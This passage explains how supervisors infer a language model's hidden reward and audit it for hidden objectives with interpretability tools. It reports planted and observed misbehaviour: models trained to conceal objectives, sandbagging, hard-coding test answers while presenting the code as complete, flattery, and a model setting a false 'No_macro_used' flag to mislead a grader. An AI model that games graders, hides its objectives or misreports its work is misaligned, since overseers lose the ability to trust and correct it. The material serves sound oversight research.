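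Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, tiny errors in the observed policy can produce an error in the inferred reward close to the maximum of 1. The simplest example is a near-tie between two actions. A Boltzmann-rational learner that picks the first action 50.1% of the time slightly prefers it, but a supervisor who estimates 49.9% will infer the opposite preference. The distance measure ignores the scale of rewards, so it counts this as a complete reversal even though the learner's preference was slight. The supervisor should worry more about a near-tie if one of the actions would seriously harm others, since a small difference in reward can accompany a large difference in harm.

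These are worst cases, and knowing more about the reward can exclude some of them. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best, so a mistake about it does no harm. But the supervisor must be sure the true reward has the form she assumes. Skalse and Abate also cite an algorithm by Viano and colleagues that reduces the effect of wrong transition probabilities.

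These mistakes are often less of a risk for an examiner of a language model than for the robot's supervisor, because the examiner knows exactly how each token changes the text and the discount factor is usually 1. She loses part of this advantage if the model learned by using a search engine or talking to simulated customers, because she then has to estimate how they would have responded.

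## Can the reward behind a language model be inferred from its outputs?

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. This penalty determines how much a given reward should change the probability of each answer, so a supervisor who can see those probabilities before and after training can infer the reward.

### From two models to a reward

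The starting model is known as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is a whole response, $r$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ makes the model respond less to the reward, so this $\beta$ works like $\lambda$ in the earlier sections, not like the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula.

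The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Substituting this for $r$ in the quantity that training maximises gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The term $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

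The first term of the rearranged equation is the implicit reward, an idea that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, credit to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the supervisor can use the first to compare the rewards of two answers to the same question, but not of answers to different questions. The second term is the only form potential shaping can take when the whole response counts as one action, because there are no later states to value.

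Suppose a user asks a language model for its opinion of a weak poem. The hidden reward is 0 for honest criticism, 1 for mild praise and 2 for flattery, and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reward | Before training | Multiplied by $e^r$ | After training | ln(after/before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest criticism | 0 | 70% | 0.700 | 43.5% | −0.48 |
| Mild praise | 1 | 28% | 0.761 | 47.3% | 0.52 |
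| Flattery | 2 | 2% | 0.148 | 9.2% | 1.52 |

The gaps in the last column are all 1, which is the true difference in reward. If the supervisor had seen only the trained model, she would probably have ranked flattery last, since it is still the rarest answer. A wrong $\beta$ would change only the scale, as a wrong $\lambda$ does in Jacq's formula.

She can also use just the models from before and after training, however many updates came between them, as long as the training reached its best policy. With Jacq's formula, she would need consecutive snapshots.

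### Any two models define a reward

Like Jacq's formula, this one gives an answer even when there was no reward. Training a model $\pi_1$ on the reward $\beta \ln (\pi_2/\pi_1)$ would produce exactly the model $\pi_2$. This holds for any two models with the same support, meaning that any response possible under one is possible under the other.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used this fact to compare models from different companies. The researchers asked which reward would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, given the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Freedom" had the highest implicit reward of any token, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. This reward is hypothetical,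 since Meta did not make Llama by training Gemma on it.

An implicit reward therefore describes how two models differ, but doesn't show that anyone used such a reward. The supervisor can treat it as an estimate of the hidden reward only if they know from another source that the developer trained one model from the other with a reward and a penalty of this kind.

The reward may contain preferences that no developer chose. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The underlying language models differed in the same way, and the difference appeared even when the team trained both kinds of reward model on identical preference data. A supervisor who correctly inferred an odd preference for the word "Freedom" could therefore be wrong to think that someone intended it.

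### Where the formula goes wrong

Rare tokens can make the inferred reward wrong because the formula depends on ratios. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, much more than the 1.5 for flattery in the example. In a real network this rise is probably noise, since training would almost never have sampled the token, but the formula implies that the token has a very high reward. The problem is worse for long responses, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and a single improbable token can outweigh the rest.

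Christian and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. If the probabilities are $p$ before and $q$ after, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p)$$

To test this score, they trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing in the world with words from a list of ten related to authority, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". On nine questions held back from training, the altered model always answered with one of the ten words. They then compared eight ways of scoring the difference between the altered model and the original.

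When the test questions had the same formatting as the training questions, four of the measures put all ten words in their top ten, but the plain log-ratio did not. The weighted score was one of the four, and no other measure did better when the formatting differed. Of the moral-word categories the team checked, only authority words had a nonzero score.

This is good evidence that the score can detect a change in a model's answers. However, the change was large and confined to one-word answers. The team made it by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples, so there was no reward to recover.

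The weighting also makes the reward harder to infer. In the poem example, the weighted scores are −0.27 for criticism, 0.20 for mild praise and 0.09 for flattery. Mild praise scores highest because its probability changed most visibly, although flattery earned twice the reward. An examiner could use the weighted scores to find which answers changed noticeably in probability, then estimate their rewards from the plain log-ratios.

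Unfinished training produces a similar error. Suppose the learner stores one adjustable number for each answer, converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax function, and follows the gradient of the average reward. A small update then changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The average at the start is 0.32, so the changes are proportional to −0.22 for criticism, 0.19 for mild praise and 0.03 for flattery. Someone inspecting an early snapshot would conclude that mild praise is the best answer, because the learner rarely produces flattery at first. Real networks share parameters among all answers, so the distortion would be harder to predict.

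If the model went through several training stages, the log-ratio between the first and last models is the sum of the log-ratios for each stage. Suppose the developer notices the flattery and adds a second stage, again with $\beta = 1$, that penalises it by 2 and leaves the other answers alone. Comparing the first model with the last then gives relative rewards of 0 for criticism, 1 for mild praise and 0 for flattery. The supervisor would not discover that the developer had rewarded flattery in the first stage. She could recover both rewards if she had a snapshot taken between the stages. If one of the stages was supervised fine-tuning, its effects would also appear in the sum as though they came from a reward.

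The inference also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores each response relative to the model's other responses to the same prompt. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the penalty for moving away from the reference model has less effective weight when the model concentrates on a single answer. In effect, $\beta$ varies between prompts, so the same gap in log-ratios could correspond to a large difference in reward on one prompt and a small one on another.

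### An early attempt with toxic text

An examiner who sees only text can't look up log-ratios, but she can collect responses from before and after training and search for a reward that gives the later ones higher scores. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia language models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to be less toxic, using PPO with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then used this method to try to recover that reward.

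The reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of the numbers a frozen language model computes when it reads a text. The weights were adjusted until non-toxic sentences scored higher than toxic ones, with an extra penalty for pairs in which the toxic sentence scored higher. The sentences came from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, with 1,500 used to fit the reward and 500 to test it, and half of each set was toxic.

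In good runs, the inferred rewards classified 84% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, according to the main text. The paper's error breakdown implies lower figures of about 75% and 85%. The smaller model's reward missed half the toxic sentences.

In poor runs, the smaller model's inferred reward labelled every sentence as non-toxic, which gives 50% accuracy. The larger model's reward identified only 18% of the toxic sentences. Joselowitz and colleagues traced these failures to the original training, which had changed the toxicity of the models' outputs so little that comparing outputs from before and after revealed little. A supervisor in this position could easily conclude that the training had nothing to do with toxicity.

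Even the runs that performed well left the reward uncertain. In 60 rounds of fitting, Joselowitz and colleagues obtained 60 different reward functions for the smaller model. They examined eight that performed similarly well and found that some gave large penalties for toxic text while others gave large bonuses for non-toxic text. They regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for someone trying to find out what a particular company rewarded.

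Training on a good inferred reward cut the smaller model's toxicity rate on a standard set of prompts from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after training on the true reward. Training on a poor inferred reward raised it to 16.5%.

The good results probably overstate what an auditor could achieve. The researchers describe their set-up as learning from "perfect demonstrations", and the toxic and non-toxic sentences came from a labelled dataset. A real model's outputs would be a less tidy mixture, and nobody would tell the auditor to look for toxicity.

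### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, took the ambiguity more seriously by estimating a probability distribution over rewards, which shows how uncertain the inferred reward is. Their main experiments also used a toxicity classifier as the hidden reward, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The auditor gives the same prompt to the model from before training and the model from after it, and each writes about 20 tokens. She assumes that the trained model's text, $y^+$, usually has a higher reward than the original model's text, $y^-$. The probability that it does is

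$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha\, \theta \cdot \left(\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)\right)\right)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of choices between two options. The list $\phi(y)$ contains the numbers a frozen language model computes from the text, averaged over its tokens. The weights $\theta$ define the reward, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how reliably the option with the higher reward is chosen.

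The auditor starts with a broad bell curve centred on zero for each weight, then updates these curves with Bayes' rule, using the pairs as evidence. The result is called the posterior. Suppose the trained model's texts are politer and shorter than the original model's. A reward for politeness and a reward for brevity would both fit, so the posterior should stay wide until the auditor has seen enough pairs in which the politer text is not the shorter one.

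The researchers divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next. They then measured how often the final reward gave the trained model's text the higher score, and how often it scored a good text above a bad one, where "good" means non-toxic or, in a second experiment, helpful.

| Hidden reward | Model | Trained model's text scores higher | Good text outscores bad text |
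| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low toxicity | Llama 3.2 1B | 75.2% | 83% |
| Low toxicity | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.2 1B | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 70% |

No reward could reach 100% on the pairs, because many of them contain two harmless texts. The toxicity reward was clearly easier to recover from the larger model, but there was almost no improvement on helpfulness, a subtler quality.

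#### What the shrinking posterior means

Over the five rounds, the posterior became narrower. Bou and colleagues measure its width by the logarithm of its volume, which was −196 when they fitted the 1-billion-parameter model's reward in a single round and −897 when they used five. Accuracy on the pairs hardly changed, at 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five. They take the narrowing as evidence that their procedure makes the reward more identifiable, even where accuracy doesn't reflect it.

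Under Bayes' rule, an auditor reaches the same posterior whether they use the same evidence all at once or in five parts. The extra narrowing therefore came from approximations in the calculation if both versions used the same pairs, or from the additional data if the five-round version used more pairs.

A posterior of this kind would also narrow, around weights close to zero, if coin tosses decided which text in each pair counted as better. Its width therefore describes how precisely the data determine the weights, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. It can't show that this assumption is true. If a company rewarded code for passing its tests, an average of per-token numbers might be unable to express that reward, but the auditor would still get a narrow posterior over the rewards that such an average could express.

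#### Spurious features and retraining

The team also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether the method could detect them. For each text, the posterior gives a range of possible rewards, and this range was wider for texts that followed the altered prompts. The width of the range ranked an altered case above an ordinary one 86–88% of the time. The average inferred reward did so 63–70% of the time, and the toxicity classifier 55–58%, little better than chance.

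The uncertainty rose with a text's distance from the texts used for fitting, with a correlation of 0.989. Much of this follows from the method, because the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features, and unusual texts have larger features. High uncertainty is still a useful warning that the inferred reward may not apply to a text. It doesn't show whether the trained model has learned to rely on a misleading keyword, which the auditor would have to test on the model.

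As a final check, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true classifier.

Retraining can therefore show that a reward is badly wrong, but a reward that passes the test isn't necessarily the true one. A supervisor with read-only access would have to retrain a substitute for the company's model, and a poor result could be due to the substitute rather than the reward. Retraining is optional in the framework, so she could still do the other steps.

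The main difference between these experiments and a real audit is that the researchers knew the reward. They chose prompts that tend to bring out toxic language and could check their answer against the classifier. An auditor who didn't know what to look for might use prompts about cooking and find almost no difference between the two models. Even with suitable prompts, she would get a long list of weights on unnamed features and have to score many texts to work out what they mean.

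*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) proposes concentrating on the pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, since these are the most informative about what that reward is missing. In the paper's tests on models trained to be less toxic, this method outperformed existing IRL methods on several measures.

### The same answer in different words

If the examiner can see probabilities, she could use the implicit reward, which needs no list of features. But it can be inaccurate for responses that express a familiar idea in new words. Razin and colleagues compared it with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of a response. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

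In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time and almost always preferred disagreement.

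This happens because probabilities have to add up to 1. Making "yes" more likely at some point in a response takes probability away from other words, including "certainly", even though it means much the same. The explicit model doesn't have this constraint. Similar meanings also tend to have similar internal representations, so raising the score of one wording usually raises the score of the other.

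The difference was smaller on realistic data. After training on general conversations, the explicit models ranked 75% of new pairs correctly and the implicit ones 65%. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, these figures fell to 67% and 60%. On mathematics and programming, however, the implicit models did better, ranking 72% correctly against 62% for the explicit ones. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this to future work.

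These models learned directly from preferences, so the percentages may not hold for the supervisor's learner, which is trained on a reward. The same underlying problem is still likely to arise, since any language model divides its probability among different wordings. An examiner who wants to know whether a company rewarded agreement should therefore compare the total probability of many ways of agreeing before and after training, instead of relying on one phrase.

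Another of the paper's experiments is more encouraging for the examiner. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer correct solutions to a puzzle in which the solver must find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit rewards ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, yet the models never produced a correct route. An examiner who only sampled answers would have seen only incorrect routes, but with access to the models' probabilities, she could have scored routes of her own and discovered what the training favoured.

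### Inferring a reward as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers the reward as a Python program, which is easier for a person to interpret than a list of unnamed weights or a table of log-ratios. The method gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour, and prompts it to write several programs that score the expert's situations higher than the random ones. It keeps the programs that best separate the two kinds of behaviour, shows the language model the cases they get wrong, and prompts it for improved versions. If necessary, it also trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's behaviour to the examples, which can reveal loopholes in the program.

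In 20 maze tasks, GRACE needed only eight expert examples per task to find programs that perfectly separated expert from random behaviour. Agents trained on a single program covering many of the tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for an older imitation method that had 2,000 examples per task. GRACE also worked on simulated robots and on tasks in a phone's clock app. It was less successful with a humanoid robot, whose state is a long list of numbers that was hard for the language model to interpret.

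Separating experts from random agents is an easy test that many different programs can pass. In one task, opening a matching door, agents trained on the inferred program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. A readable program is still a guess about the hidden reward, and its clarity could make it seem more certain than it is.

Sapora and colleagues did not test GRACE on language models' answers. It seems better suited to rewards that are themselves short programs, such as checks on an answer's format, than to a neural network's helpfulness scores. If several programs fit the observed answers equally well, an examiner could read them to find a prompt on which they score different answers highest, and then see which answer the training had made more likely.

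## Does looking inside the network reveal hidden objectives?

A reward-seeking model can pass the same tests as one that follows its developer's intentions, but the two may compute their answers differently. The reward-seeking model has to represent the grader somewhere in its network, which the other model doesn't need to do, so a supervisor who can read the activations might be able to tell them apart.

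As with Alice's poker program, the obstacle is that the numbers inside a neural network aren't labelled with what they represent. Interpretability research tries to supply those labels.

### Tools for reading activations

A language model's activations come as one long list of numbers per layer for every token, and $h$ stands for one of these lists below. The main reading tools differ in what they turn $h$ into:

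| Tool | Input | Output | What counts as an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | An activation | The probability that some property is present | A false alarm or a miss |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features | A poor reconstruction, a missing feature or a wrong label |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | A wrong answer |
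| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A few paragraphs of description | A poor reconstruction or a false statement |

To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without a property, such as cheating on a task. She then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it isn't. If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, then weights of 1.5 and 0.5 with $b = -1$ would give a probability of 82%.

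Probes take little compute to run. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time.

Even an accurate probe can raise more false alarms than correct ones when the property it detects is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 involves cheating, and a probe catches 90% of the cheating but flags 1% of honest responses. In 100,000 responses, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A probe also needs labelled examples, so a supervisor has to suspect a particular objective before she can look for it.

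Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Researchers turned to them because single neurons often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of features from a much longer list:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

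Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that the reconstruction $\hat h$ stays close to $h$ while most of the numbers in $f$ are zero. The nonzero ones are the active features. Features come without descriptions, and an autoencoder can have millions of them, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the descriptions and then scores their quality.

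Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Performance usually fell to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A hidden objective could be in what the autoencoder drops. Cammarata now holds, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence and that researchers can understand most neurons in large models without an autoencoder.

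Someone still has to interpret a list of features, so other tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Activation oracles also answer such questions, so an auditor could ask one what the inspected model is planning. Researchers train these tools on cases where they already know the answer, and nobody has such cases for a hidden objective.

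*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text. Nobody can check these descriptions directly, because nobody knows what the activations encode. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that a second copy of the model instead tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the description counts as good if the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

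Both copies first practise on summaries of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the describing copy for descriptions that the other copy can turn back into the activation. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The practice stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

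A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more accurate description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked statements about the text the model was reading, which can be compared with the text itself. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat through training even as the reconstructions improved. Most of the false statements were on topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements were right more often when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. An auditor can use both patterns to judge which statements to trust, but the researchers established them only for statements about the text. They have no such check for statements about what the model believes or wants.

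### The auditing game

To test whether any of this helps people discover an objective, researchers need a model whose objective they know and the auditors don't. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a reward-hacking objective and used adversarial training to make the model conceal it. Teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

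That count doesn't show how much the network's internals contributed, because an auditor can also discover an objective from text alone. The same study introduced user persona sampling, in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. It also used plain text completion, in which the model continues a passage with no chat format. Either technique can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant, without access to activations. If the training data describe the objective, an auditor who can search the data can find it even more directly.

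In a later experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated agents investigate the same model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder were better than baseline agents at finding the root cause of the model's misbehaviour. They could succeed without the training data that had caused it, which agents in earlier work had not done, and the autoencoder hadn't been trained on that data either. This is the most encouraging result for a supervisor who can't see the reward function, since she may not have the training data either, but it concerns a single model with a single planted objective.

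In another auditing game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access, which let auditors read only the models' text, was not enough.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools. AuditBench instead uses an automated investigator and gives it 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding the expected test answers to impossible coding problems and presenting the code as a complete solution.

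Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. An automated questioner collected confessions, and another language model rewrote them as answers that revealed nothing. Half the models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions, through Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), and these hid their objectives better.

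The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target and set its instructions, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 configurations. These are some of the overall results:

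| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the target's answer), with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
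| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A test that allows ten guesses is lenient, because an auditor with one right hypothesis and nine wrong ones still has to work out which one is right.

The three best tools need no access to activations. The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows what a middle layer would predict as the next token. On models that had trained on documents and then only imitated the rewritten answers, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the models trained with KTO, the investigator did worse with white-box tools than with plain chat, by 3.5 percentage points for document training and 3.8 for conversations.

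How the team had trained the target model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which the team had trained on conversations and then with KTO. On that hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Text completion with generated prompts found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, as expected, since those models had practised continuing documents. A supervisor who doesn't know how a company trained its model can't tell which of these success rates to expect.

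#### Evidence that the investigator did not use

White-box tools sometimes helped the investigator find planted behaviours. One such behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when someone brings up specific legislation. On one version of this model, the investigator found it in 1 run of 16 using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

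Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the investigator discover this. But when the investigator had the model write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, a clue from its training data that the investigator then followed up.

In other cases a tool produced good evidence, but the investigator failed to use it well. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. With prefilling, it often started the target's answer with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. When the investigator read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs without them, and in half of the runs with summaries its questions followed Petri's suggestions, such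 as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have.

The most instructive failure involved the model that wrote test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. It could easily have tested whether the model was writing in the answers, but it had to think of that first. A more capable investigator might have done so, and the researchers expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a better investigator would presumably also do better with chat alone, so white-box tools wouldn't necessarily gain the most.

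AuditBench tests whether an auditor can find out what a model does. None of its 14 behaviours came from training on a reward, and an auditor who identified a behaviour would still have to infer what reward, if any, had produced it.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

A planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training. Sheshadri's team acknowledge this, citing evidence from Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two versions. An objective that emerged over a long training run could be more spread out.

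*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors use the traces. Suppose a developer has trained a model to keep a certain word secret. The auditor looks at which concepts are active just as the model starts its answer, and picks out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. Similar strategies work on the models from the auditing game, but they all depend on the hidden information being out of place in the conversation.

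To see how the tools perform without this help, the team looked for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran several language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and sampled 30 answers to each. Another model flagged unexpected answers, and an automated investigator then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those answers.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function that adds `min` to a random whole number below `max`. With 10 as `max` and 2 as `min`, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made mistakes of this kind in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, so the original names had misled it.

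Each such experiment tests whether an edit changes the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted it as a change if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved by at most 15. They asked a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, whether each edit would change the behaviour. The predictor could read the transcript but couldn't run the edit. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

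None of the three tools improved the predictor's answers. This held for both target models and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either. The tools' output did change the predictor's answers, but the improvements were offset by new errors.

The natural language autoencoder's descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused. But on questions where the edit mattered, they stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the connection from the two concepts appearing near each other, which it could already do from the transcript.

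This is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted behaviours will carry over, but it doesn't show that the tools would miss a natural hidden objective. All the causes in the study were features of the prompt, which the predictor could read directly. An objective learned in training might not be visible in any transcript, and in that case the activations would add more information. Karvonen and colleagues note a similar limitation of their own test, whose questions could be answered by simply running the edit. They still consider failure on questions with checkable answers a bad sign for questions whose answers can't be checked.

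Reading activations has helped diagnose at least one fault that nobody had planted. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts with a natural language autoencoder and found references to the eventual language long before the model began writing in it. In the Russian transcript, the references began before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

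The team needed the training data to confirm the explanation. Without those data, a supervisor would have found it plausible but could not have confirmed it. It is also unclear how much the tool contributed, because Karvonen's team found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in this and three other published cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

### A concept in the network may not be a goal

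If an examiner finds a representation of the grader in a model's activations, this shows that the model has some concept of a grader, which its answers alone might not have shown. It doesn't show that pleasing the grader is the model's objective, because a model can represent something without pursuing it. For example, a model has to represent tax fraud in order to refuse to help with it.

In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that generate code), but it used one anyway and put a line at the top of its script that set `No_macro_used=True`. Its written output contained no reasoning about this. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader. Because these descriptions fit the behaviour, it is plausible that the model was trying to mislead a grader, although the same kind of tool also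 produces false details.

Showing that a concept drives a choice requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente's team did this for Opus 4.6, using a conflict like the one o3 faced between a user's request for an odd number and a grader's preference for even ones. Opus always gave an odd number when the instructions didn't mention a reward, and almost always gave an even one when they did. Its answers never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did.

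The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, so that it described even numbers as penalised. They turned both versions back into activations, subtracted one from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit mentioned no particular number, so the result suggests that the description had captured a belief the model was acting on. When the researchers used the same method to try to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded only about half the time.

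A supervisor with read-only access can't alter activations. In the odd-number case she wouldn't need to, because she could rewrite the prompt so that the grader rewards odd numbers and see whether the answers change. But this works only because the belief came from the prompt. If a model learned during training what graders tend to reward, the prompt doesn't contain the belief, and contradicting it there might not remove it. She can still find the concept in the activations and see whether it appears more often when the model misbehaves, but that is a correlation, as is the signal that Goodfire's probes detect.

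Even proof that a model pursues some goal would identify only the objective it learned. That objective may differ from the one rewarded in training, as it did for the coin agent.

### Where the method stands

Developers are using these tools despite their faults. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

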